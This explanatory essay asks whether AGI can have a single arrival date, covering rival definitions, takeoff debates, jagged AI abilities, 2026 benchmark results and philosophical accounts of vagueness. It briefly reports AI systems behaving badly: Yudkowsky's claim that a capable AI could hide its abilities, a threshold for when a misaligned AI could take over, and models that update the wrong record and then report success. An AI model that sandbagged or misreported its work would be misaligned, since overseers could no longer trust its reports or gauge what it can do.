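# AI timescales and whether AGI has a date

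## What an AGI date is supposed to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all intellectual tasks. Computer scientists took up the term around 2000. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some of them felt their colleagues had narrowed the field to single tasks such as chess. Several leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and people forecast its arrival by giving a year.

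Giving a year for AGI assumes that AI becomes human-level at a specific point in time. It also assumes that people who name different years are predicting the same event. Neither assumption is safe, partly because of how AGI is defined.

### Two definitions

Tobias Baumann writes in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that AGI, or "human-level" AI, is commonly defined as the ability to perform "any intellectual task that a human is capable of". OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web quoted that definition on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*.

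The differences in wording could move the date by years. Under the broad definition, a single lasting weakness is enough to keep an AI from counting as AGI. An AI that outdoes every human at mathematics, law and programming but cannot learn the routines of an unfamiliar office would fail, because learning them is an intellectual task that humans can do. It could still pass OpenAI's test if the work it does better than people makes up "most" of the total (presumably by value, though the Charter doesn't specify).

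OpenAI's definition is stricter in other respects. It requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans, whereas the broad definition only requires them to succeed. It also covers economically valuable work, which includes plumbing and nursing and so isn't purely intellectual. An AI that equalled people at every desk task but needed someone to set up and check each job would arguably meet the broad definition but not OpenAI's. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, and it isn't obvious which of the two dates would come first.

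Physical work used to be a more secure part of the idea of AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and a later proposal, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Computers got better at mathematics while robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. According to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical work, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The change in definition was enough to bring AGI closer, even with no improvement in the machines.

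Neither definition specifies which humans to compare with. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay on the history of the term, asks, "Better than some humans, or all of them?" No living person can do every intellectual task that some human can do, so "a human" might mean a typical adult or, as a far more demanding standard, the best specialist at each task.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

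Researchers can agree about what AI models do and still disagree about the date of AGI, because they define it differently. Some think the date has already passed. George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked to do almost anything. If the "general" in AGI means only breadth, AGI arrived with those models, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, who has also long worked on the subject, wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading, a standard current models do not meet.

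### Timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold. Ben Pace, in an entry for the online forum LessWrong, lists several such thresholds, including human-level AI, beating particular benchmarks, and simulating a mouse-level intelligence. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses "AI timelines" to mean the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world, a threshold based on AI's effects rather than its abilities.

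Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* at the Effective Altruism Forum put about 25% on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Five years is the median, the point by which the commenter thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Journalists and people in conversation tend to report only the median. But half of this commenter's probability lies beyond five years, and the median doesn't show how that half is spread. Most of it might fall in years six to ten, or much of it might stretch to the end of the century.

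OpenAI's Charter ties a major commitment to such a number. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means a median date less than two years away. To apply it, OpenAI would have to decide what counts as "success", and the broad definition and its own could easily give different answers in the same month.

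The distribution represents uncertainty due to limited evidence well. Forethought says of AI's transformative effects that "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down", and more evidence would narrow the spread. It would do less to settle a disagreement about what "AGI" means. Two forecasters could share every expectation about what AI will do in each coming year and still report different AGI dates, because one uses the broad definition and the other uses OpenAI's. The blog Planned Obsolescence observes that even people relatively sceptical of extinction risk now have timelines of "ten years or five years or negative two months", the last meaning that AGI is already here. For the same expected future, a less demanding definition gives an earlier AGI date and a longer wait before anything drastic happens.

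### Takeoff, and the moment in the middle

That later stretch is called takeoff, the transition from weaker AI to very powerful AI. Its speed is the time between two reference points, which are stated conditions that mark its start and end. Pace uses human-level AI to separate timelines, which concern how long until it arrives, from takeoff, which concerns what happens afterwards. The same assumed moment therefore ends the first forecast and starts the second.

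The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to establish this usage. *Superintelligence 6*, written for an online reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's picture, in which machine intelligence passes the human level, then a "crossover" after which most of the input to its further growth comes from the AI itself, then the combined level of all human civilisation, and then strong superintelligence. A takeoff is slow if going from human level to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the same three categories and adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are "generally ambiguous".

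The categories come from an older dispute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces to a 2008 blog debate. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with decades of inventions feeding further inventions and "no single moment when 'industrialization happened'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expected that once researchers could build human-like AIs, extra computing power and the AIs' own contributions would lead to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years. In later rounds of the debate, Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear bomb, which you either have or don't have, with no slightly worse bomb beforehand to give warning.

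In Yudkowsky's picture of sudden takeoff, a date for human-level AI makes sense. If only two weeks separate the first AI that anyone would call human-level from an unmistakable superintelligence, every definition whose threshold lies between them gives the same date to within two weeks, and arguing over definitions is a waste of time. But if that transition takes thirty years, the date can vary by up to thirty years depending on which definition a forecaster uses. The idea of a single moment fits the theory of sudden takeoff best, but people who reject that theory now use the same vocabulary.

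Some of the gradualists did try to do without it. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay by a leading AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff by economic output: there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The first doubling means growth of about 19% a year, the second 100%, against a little under 3% at the recent pace of one doubling every 25 years. Nothing in that criterion requires anyone to say when AI became human-level. (Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.)

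Researcher Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Three years is gradual by Yudkowsky's standard but alarmingly fast by most others. It is also long enough that different definitions of AGI can give dates a few years apart.

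Whether "transformative AI" has one date or several depends on how far apart its reference points are, and people disagree about that. In the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter distinguished three points: when AI could take over if it were misaligned, when it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. The commenter expected the first to come years after the other two. The thread also contains an argument for a much smaller gap, because by the time half of all people are unemployable, AI may be doing conceptual research on algorithms more than 100 times faster than now. At that rate, ten years of human thinking would take about five weeks.

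Doubts about the starting point arose soon after the book was published. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal very quickly once it had the internet. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a member of the reading group asked why such an AI would not have already read most of the internet when it was less intelligent. The commenter wrote that the sudden gains looked large only "if you imagine AI appearing fully formed at human-level".

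### Baumann's essay

Baumann criticized this starting point in a short essay, posted on 28 March 2018 on a personal website about reducing future suffering. This was about a month after Christiano's piece and two weeks before the news reports of OpenAI's Charter. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with the same concern, also published the essay on its blog. Baumann had worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative AI at University College London, according to the *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann founded with Magnus Vinding in 2020. Baumann later wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on how to prevent the worst possible futures.

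Baumann rejects "human-level" AI as the start of the transition because AI's strengths and weaknesses are so different from ours that an AI with no remaining weaknesses would already be far ahead of us in most domains. Baumann would instead use AI's share of the world economy and measure, for example, how long that share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Baumann also distinguishes physical time from economic and political time. A transition that is fast in physical time can still be slow in economic or political time if a lot of growth or political change happens during it.

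Baumann writes, "Probably most of the following ideas have already been mentioned somewhere", which seems fair. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom jasmi.news quotes, had proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which is similar to the economic share. Baumann credits economic time to a comment on LessWrong. The essay is useful mainly because it presents these ideas together and treats the choice of reference point as a decision that somebody has to make.

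### Four questions

People who argue about AGI dates often treat four questions as one: whether the term is clear, whether there is a moment at which AI becomes AGI, whether we could recognise that moment, and whether it would matter. These questions can have different answers, as they did in September 2026.

On 3 September OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing", but closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a researchers' association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

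Defining AGI more precisely would not by itself give it a meaningful date. One could define an industrial country exactly, as one with less than half its workforce on farms, but the date a country crossed that line would mark nothing special in a process that ran for generations. Conversely, a person with only a rough idea of what a nuclear weapon is can be right that there was a first one. Yudkowsky thinks AI will be like the nuclear weapon. Altman has moved towards the view that it will be more like industrialization, saying in a 2024 interview that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year.

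Even if AGI arrived at a real and sudden moment, people might not notice. Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough AI could pretend to be less capable for as long as that served it. AGI is also hard to measure. The AGI Society says that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and the results the society collects show how much a score on a single test can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

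People disagree about whether the date would matter. Well before Astra, jasmi.news predicted that some company would declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the outside world would look "basically the same as the day before". Anyone who accepts the nuclear comparison expects the opposite. A contract can also make the date matter, whatever the technology does. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once provided that Microsoft would lose its right to use OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the agreed test was AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Accountants could have applied that test, and a great deal of money depended on it, but an AI could pass it and still fail at many of the intellectual tasks people do every day.

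## Human level as a moment: the argument from uneven abilities

Baumann's argument against the broad definition of AGI goes roughly like this:

1. AI's strengths and weaknesses lie in different places from ours, across subjects and across types of reasoning.
2. They will not come much closer to ours as AI improves.
3. So by the time AI is at least on a par with humans at every intellectual task, it will be far ahead of them at most.
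4. So "human-level AI" marks the end of the transition to powerful AI, and people are wrong to treat it as the start.

In 2018, programs were superhuman at chess and Go but tended to lack common sense, and this was the evidence that AI's abilities differ from ours. Baumann gives less support for the claim that the difference will last, saying only that we should expect it to unless we have some reason to think human and artificial intelligence will converge. That seems a fair default, but plenty of people think they have such a reason, and most of the disagreement is about whether the difference will last.

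The conclusion that AI would be far ahead of people at most tasks needs two further assumptions. AI must keep improving at a task after it matches people, and the task must leave room to do better than they do. Both assumptions hold for chess, where programs kept improving long after one beat the world champion, but neither holds for noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play perfectly. Research and engineering are presumably more like chess, but transcribing clear speech in a quiet room may be more like noughts and crosses.

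The argument also has a gap. The transition is usually said to end with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly superior to humans at *any* intellectual task. When AI first matches humans at its worst task, it isn't vastly superior at that one. So "human-level" marks the end of the transition only if being far ahead at most tasks is enough. Baumann would probably accept this, having granted in a footnote that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead big enough to prevail over all rivals, without being superintelligent.

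Besides skill, Baumann points to differences in speed, communication bandwidth, reliability, and entanglement with existing systems, and to the possibility of making any number of copies. These make AI hard to compare with humans even on a single task. Suppose an AI drafts contracts exactly as well as a competent lawyer, but 20 times as fast, and its owner can run 1,000 copies. The owner has the output of 20,000 lawyers, which "human-level" doesn't describe well. Reliability can instead favor humans. If an AI gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A person who gets 99.9% of steps right will do so 90% of the time, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

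Baumann also cites an engineering argument from Paul Christiano. AI developers face trade-offs along many dimensions, such as accuracy against speed or breadth against cost. A new technique usually improves a few of these a little, and developers use the gain where it helps most, so progress is continuous. A sudden jump would require a single dimension that unlocked everything else, so Christiano's argument won't persuade anyone who believes in a single master ability. It is a reason to doubt that there will be a jump at all, whereas uneven abilities would make "human-level" a poor description even if progress came in jumps.

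*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. Training distributes a finite amount of adjustment across a model's abilities, and the paper proves a lower bound on how unequal the gains must be when training concentrates that adjustment on a few of them. The trade-off it derives assumes a fixed budget, so developers with a bigger budget can raise every ability at once, though probably not equally.

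### Crossing dates

We can give each task a crossing date, the date on which AI first matches humans at it. Human-level AI in the broad sense then arrives on the latest of these dates. AI would reach OpenAI's threshold of "most economically valuable work" somewhere nearer the middle, depending on what each task is worth.

Suppose AI matches people at ten different tasks in 1997, 2016, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2030 and 2036. The first two are the years in which programs beat the world chess champion and a top Go professional, and the rest are made up. The first date is 1997, the median falls between 2025 and 2026, and AI has matched people at 90% of the tasks by 2030 and at all of them by 2036. Someone who thinks chess was never a serious test of intelligence can ignore 1997, but still has to choose between a median and a last date that are about ten years apart.

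In 2036, when this AI counts as human-level, it has been ahead of people at the other nine tasks for an average of 14 years. If AI takes ten years to go from drawing level to being far ahead, it is far ahead at seven of the nine, as Baumann predicts. But if it had drawn level at all ten tasks between 2030 and 2036, it would be far ahead at none. The argument therefore works only if the dates at which AI draws level are spread out compared with the time it takes to pull far ahead, and the difference between AI's abilities and ours doesn't guarantee that.

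The chess program of 1997 couldn't play Go, and neither it nor the Go program of 2016 could write a letter. Crossing dates like these mark when *some* AI first matched people at a given task. The broad definition seems to require a single AI that can do everything, which can't arrive before the last crossing date and may well arrive later.

The "all tasks" date also depends on how finely somebody lists the tasks. Suppose there are n tasks, and that the waiting times until their crossings are independent and exponentially distributed with mean m. (With an exponential wait, a task that AI hasn't yet matched is just as likely to fall next year as it was to fall this year.) With n tasks outstanding, the first crossing takes m/n on average. That leaves n − 1 tasks, so the next takes m/(n − 1), and so on until the last remaining task takes m by itself. The expected wait for the last crossing is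 the sum of these:

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

This is about 2.9m for 10 tasks and 5.2m for 100. If m is ten years, listing human abilities as 100 tasks instead of 10 moves the expected arrival of human-level AI from 29 years away to 52, although nothing about the technology has changed. The median wait for each task is 0.69m, or about seven years, however long the list is. With ten tasks, more than a third of the expected total wait comes after the ninth task is done.

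These assumptions exaggerate the effect. Exponential waits have a long tail, so the expected longest wait keeps growing as tasks are added. If each wait were instead equally likely to be anything between zero and 2m, the expected longest wait would be 2mn/(n + 1), which is 1.8m for 10 tasks and just under 2m for 100, so the length of the list would hardly matter. Assuming independence also exaggerates it, because splitting one task into ten parts that AI masters together adds nothing to the wait. Still, a forecast date for "all tasks" depends on the few that take longest and on someone's decision about which tasks to include.

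### How uneven AI has been

The usual word for uneven abilities is "jaggedness". It comes from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, who pictured the limit of what AI can do as a jagged line through tasks that seem equally hard to us. Helen Toner gives examples in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of 2024 answered about half the questions in GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions designed to resist web searches, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for staff, Claude set prices and took orders, but when a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would think about it.

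Developers usually fix any particular failure of this kind before long. Toner is more interested in why AI might go on being uneven, and suggests four reasons:

- Developers can train AI very effectively when they can check its answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good.
- A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input. A colleague of Toner's manages grants through several awkward university systems, some with out-of-date guidance, and relies on knowing whom to call.
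- A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. On the open web, or in a war, some people will be trying to make it fail.
- Some work is physical, including parts of jobs that look purely intellectual. An event planner can do most things by video call but will do a worse job without visiting the venue.

The last of these counts for less against definitions of AGI that leave out physical work, but the others support the view that AI's abilities won't soon converge on ours. Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than humans at most or all things, so the claim is about when and in what order AI passes humans at each of them. In a 2026 essay, Toner adds that if AI had climbed smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, the various definitions of AGI might all have come true at about the same time, but its uneven abilities make long gaps between those dates likely.

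GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived, looks like a very clear case of uneven abilities. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office work. These scores don't establish that Astra is far above human level at mathematics and well below it at clerical tasks, though that may be true.

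Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 original problems, of which 41 are private, so a score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41. The hardest would take a specialist in the relevant field several days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer checks it without requiring a proof. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which calls for some caution, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% without that advantage.

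*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI in simulated companies with 47 applications, including email, calendars and customer records. The AI gets one instruction and has to find the right functions among about 500. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, it must mark a deal with "Meridian Corp" as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name, the spreadsheets contain old exchange rates alongside new ones, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the instruction doesn't mention. The AI passes only if all six checks succeed, three of which verify that the wrong teams didn't get the message.

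All-or-nothing scoring lowers scores a lot. An AI that passed each of six independent checks 94% of the time would pass the whole task 69% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* scores the same benchmark by the share of objectives a model completes. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of them, or 79.3% after Artificial Analysis excludes those where it broke a rule. Under Zapier's pass-or-fail scoring, the same model gets 59% on sales tasks and 68% on marketing tasks.

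Shepard and Salimans also report no human score, so we can't tell from the 41.4% whether Astra is worse than an office worker who has to get every detail right on the first attempt without asking questions. A careful person with time to look around would probably do well, since the individual steps are easy, but that is an assumption.

The choice of tasks also affects how uneven AI looks. When models found tasks too easy, Shepard and Salimans made them harder, using tricks based on what current models get wrong. On a separate set of simple workflows, even Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97%. People who build tests look for what AI can't yet do, so benchmark scores probably make AI look more uneven than a random sample of office work would.

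Even a score of 3% can be above human level. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each. The models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra settled two, a score of 3%, and the other four models settled none. But mathematicians hadn't settled any of the 68, and many had tried. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean.

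ARC-AGI-3, the test of working out unfamiliar environments, does have a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in the set-up where it scored 99.9%. In the standard set-up, where it had only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. So there is a good case that AI crossed the human level on this test in September 2026, but whether it did depends on which software counts as part of the AI.

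These results support the claim that AI's abilities differ from ours, though less dramatically than the gap between 97.6% and 41.4% suggests. A person who could solve 40 of Epoch AI's problems would be unlikely to regularly update the wrong customer's record and report success. In the April tests by Shepard and Salimans, 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved this kind of false confidence.

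### If one ability drives the rest

The obvious reason to expect convergence is that AI's abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, and of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method psychologists use to measure general intelligence in people, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in humans, but it accounted for 90% across 19 AI models and five benchmarks.

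If a single general ability lies behind AI's benchmark scores, its remaining weaknesses may all come from a shortage of that ability, and developers who fix the shortage will fix them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" explanation. Under the alternative "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern in the scores: Anthropic's models do well at working as agents but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, which seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

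The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks the general factor's share of the variation peaked at 92% in 2023–24, then fell to 64% after developers released models specialised in reasoning. The first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four, so the fall may be noise.

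More importantly, abilities can be perfectly correlated and still cross the human level at very different times. Suppose a single general ability rises by 10 points a year, and AI matches people at chess when it reaches 20 and at running an office when it reaches 90. The two skills are perfectly correlated, but AI reaches the human level in them seven years apart. Baumann's argument requires only that AI's abilities be at different distances from the human level, which can be true even when those abilities are correlated across models.

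The objection is stronger if the general ability is an ability to learn. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Such an AI could learn any human skill it still lacked in about the time a person takes to learn a trade, or much less if it also ran faster. It would then reach human level in all its remaining skills within a few years of one event, so the date of that event would be worth forecasting. "Human-level" would still be a bad description, because the AI would already be far ahead of humans at mathematics and much else. But Baumann would be wrong that human level marks only the end of the transition, since human-level learning would start the final stage.

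Astra is weak evidence against this. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the typical person but failed most of AutomationBench. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and learning them efficiently may not be the same ability as learning a job.

### If tools fill the gaps

A weakness matters less if engineers can fix it in a few months. In April 2026 the best score on AutomationBench was 9.9%. Astra scored 41.4% in September, and by early December the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% on human resources tasks to 68% on marketing and operations. If other gaps close this quickly, AI will reach human level in its last few abilities soon after the rest, and will have little time to pull further ahead in between.

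Some gaps close without the model improving. Preserving Astra's reasoning between requests added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3. Shepard and Salimans gave models a hint sheet that listed which functions to call but not the values to enter, and even small models then scored around 80–100%. Without hints, Haiku scored 1.5%. So the models could carry out the steps but couldn't work out which steps to take.

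But somebody had to write the hints, and knowing which steps to take is a large part of most office jobs. Giving models more convenient tools helped much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 9.6% to 12.8% with simplified functions, and to 14.3% when it saw only the ones it needed. If people have to prepare each job in this way, the AI has reached human level only with their help. This may be changing. In another ARC-AGI-3 set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games.

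Tools therefore weaken Baumann's argument most where software can close the gap. There, AI may reach the human level at its last task within months of reaching it at a typical one. Tools help less where the AI lacks unwritten knowledge or faces people who want it to fail. The order of events is the same in either case, since AI that needs a tool to reach the human level at its worst task is already well past that level at others.

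### If AI speeds up AI research

Once AI can do AI research, it could work on its own remaining weaknesses, and abilities that would have taken decades to reach human level might all get there within a year or two. Toner mentions this as a standard reason to expect jaggedness to go away and says it might be right.

Suppose that, in the invented example, all progress from the start of 2027 is ten times as fast. The crossing due in 2030 would then take about four months instead of three years, and the one due in 2036 about eleven months instead of nine years. The last column shows what happens if the speed-up reaches every task except the last.

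| Threshold | No speed-up | Everything ten times faster | Everything except the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks | 2025–26 | 2025–26 | 2025–26 |
| 90% of tasks | 2030 | spring 2027 | spring 2027 |
| All tasks | 2036 | late 2027 | 2036 |

With a general speed-up, the gap between AI reaching human level on half of the tasks and on all of them falls from over ten years to under two and a half. The gap between 90% and all of the tasks falls from six years to seven months. A forecaster who said "AGI in 2027" would be right whether the threshold was 90% or all of the tasks, so for most practical purposes AGI would have a date.

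The speed-up doesn't change Baumann's conclusion about order. The AI of late 2027 has made all the progress it would otherwise have made by 2036, so it is just as far ahead of people at the other nine tasks, and "human-level" still describes the end of the process. But the speed-up removes the long calendar interval that made the choice of definition important, and with it much of the practical reason to care about the argument.

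How likely this is depends partly on when AI matches human researchers at AI research. If that happens early, AI will still be below human level at many other tasks, and it could then reach human level at them within a short period. If research turns out to need the judgement and unwritten knowledge that AI is slowest to acquire, it will be among the last tasks where AI matches humans, and AI will already have matched them at most other tasks over a much longer period.

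It also depends on whether faster research helps with the tasks that lag. Very fast AI researchers might find ways to train models without automatic checking, which would address one of Toner's four reasons. It is harder to see how they could speed up a business strategy that takes years to prove itself, or earn the trust of a vendor who trusts only long-time partners. If faster research doesn't help with even one task on the list, a speed-up everywhere else makes AI more uneven. In the last column of the table, the 90% date and the "all tasks" date are almost nine years apart, compared with six if research had never sped up.

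## Vague and ambiguous terms: what kind of date AGI can have

Even a forecaster who knew the exact day AI would match people at each task might be unable to say when AGI will arrive, because "AGI" has several meanings, most of them vague.

A term is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. OpenAI's definition and the broad definition are two meanings of "AGI", and each has its own date. A term is vague if it has borderline cases even when we know which meaning the speaker intends. "Tall" is vague because some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring them to the nearest millimetre wouldn't settle whether they are. Ignorance is different from both. The world's population passed eight billion on a particular day, but nobody knows which, and the United Nations chose 15 November 2022 to mark it.

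Asking speakers what they mean clears up an ambiguity, and gathering evidence reduces ignorance, but neither reduces vagueness much. Someone can draw a line, as legislators did when they made 18 the age of adulthood, but that line is a choice rather than a discovery about when childhood ends.

Definitions of AGI that look exact tend to be vague too. In the comments on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post of February 2026, one reader insisted that AGI is all or nothing, and that an AI is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Another reader replied that people would soon find a few failures too unimportant to count, and the definition would blur in use. It is already a little vague, because it leaves open who is typical and whether an AI that succeeds 19 times out of 20 "can do" the task. In OpenAI's definition, "most economically valuable work" presumably means more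 than half, but "highly autonomous" has no numerical threshold. An AI that asks its manager one question a week probably qualifies and one that asks every five minutes doesn't, but the definition doesn't settle the cases in between.

### A heap of models

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, starts from a single grain of sand, which isn't a heap. Adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So no number of grains, added one at a time, will make a heap.

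The same argument works with AI models in place of grains. In a hypothetical series of models numbered from 0 to 1,000, each model can do one more task out of a thousand than the model before it.

1. Model 0, which can't do anything, isn't AGI.
2. If a model isn't AGI, then the next model, which can do only one more task, isn't AGI either.
3. So model 1,000, which can do every intellectual task, isn't AGI.

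The conclusion is absurd, and the reasoning only applies the second premise a thousand times, so that premise has to be at fault. But denying it seems to imply that a single task turns some model into AGI. The broad definition, taken literally, does imply this, since model 999 fails and model 1,000 passes. Few people take it that literally. Geoffrey Hinton's version, which Benjamin Todd quotes in *Do we already have AGI?*, requires AI to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive tasks, and nobody can say which task brings a model up to "nearly all".

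How much the vagueness of "AGI" blurs its date depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose an AI that can do less than 70% of tasks clearly isn't AGI, one that can do more than 90% clearly is, and anything in between is borderline. If AI gains five percentage points a year, it will be borderline for four years. If it gains 40 points a year, it will be borderline for six months, which most forecasters wouldn't mind.

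Real models also arrive in jumps. If one release took AI from 65% to 95%, its release date would be the date of AGI, however vague the term. The model would have passed through thousands of intermediate versions during training, each barely better than the last, but these would all fall within one training run, so the doubt about the date would cover months at most. If Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the nuclear bomb holds, vagueness is harmless for the same reason.

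### What a forecaster can assert

Philosophers disagree about what to say of borderline cases, and their answers give forecasters different things to assert. Take the slower example, and suppose that AI passes 70% at the start of 2026 and 90% at the start of 2030. On 1 January 2028 it can do 80% of tasks. The three best-known accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | "There is a first day of AGI" | "AGI has arrived", said on 1 January 2028 |
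|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True | Either true or false, but nobody can know which |
| Supervaluationism | True, though no particular day is definitely the first | Neither true nor false |
| Degree theory (usual rules) | Half true | Half true |

Epistemicism treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, who defends it in the 1994 book *Vagueness*, holds that "heap" and "tall" have exact boundaries that we can't know. On this view the second premise of the paradox is false, because one of the thousand steps crosses the boundary. Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. The threshold for AGI depends on how people use the word. If they had used it slightly differently, the threshold might have been 80.1% instead of 80%, and no one would have noticed. So even someone who guessed the right day would be right only by luck.

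An epistemicist can forecast AGI much as one would forecast an earthquake, by assigning a probability to each date. But even with complete records of every model, a historian in 2040 would still have to spread the probability over 2026 to 2030, and nobody could ever settle a bet on the exact year by finding out who was right.

Many people find it hard to believe that our loose use of "AGI" could determine the exact day it arrives, especially when companies redefine the word every few years. Williamson answers that meaning depends on use in ways too complicated for anyone to survey. Another argument for a sharp boundary is that calling "this model is AGI" neither true nor false seems to imply that the model neither is AGI nor isn't, which is a contradiction.

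Kit Fine's 1975 paper *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* gives the classic statement of supervaluationism. Fine counts a sentence containing a vague term as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the term precise. In the example, the acceptable thresholds run from 70% to 90%. Each threshold gives a first day of AGI, so "there is a first day" is true, but the day differs between thresholds, so no sentence of the form "AGI first arrived on this day" is true.

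Fine defends the odd-sounding idea that a "there is" claim can be true even when it has no true instance. He argues that vague terms have logical connections even in their borderline cases. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, it may be wrong to call it pink and wrong to call it red, but it's right to say that it is either pink or red.

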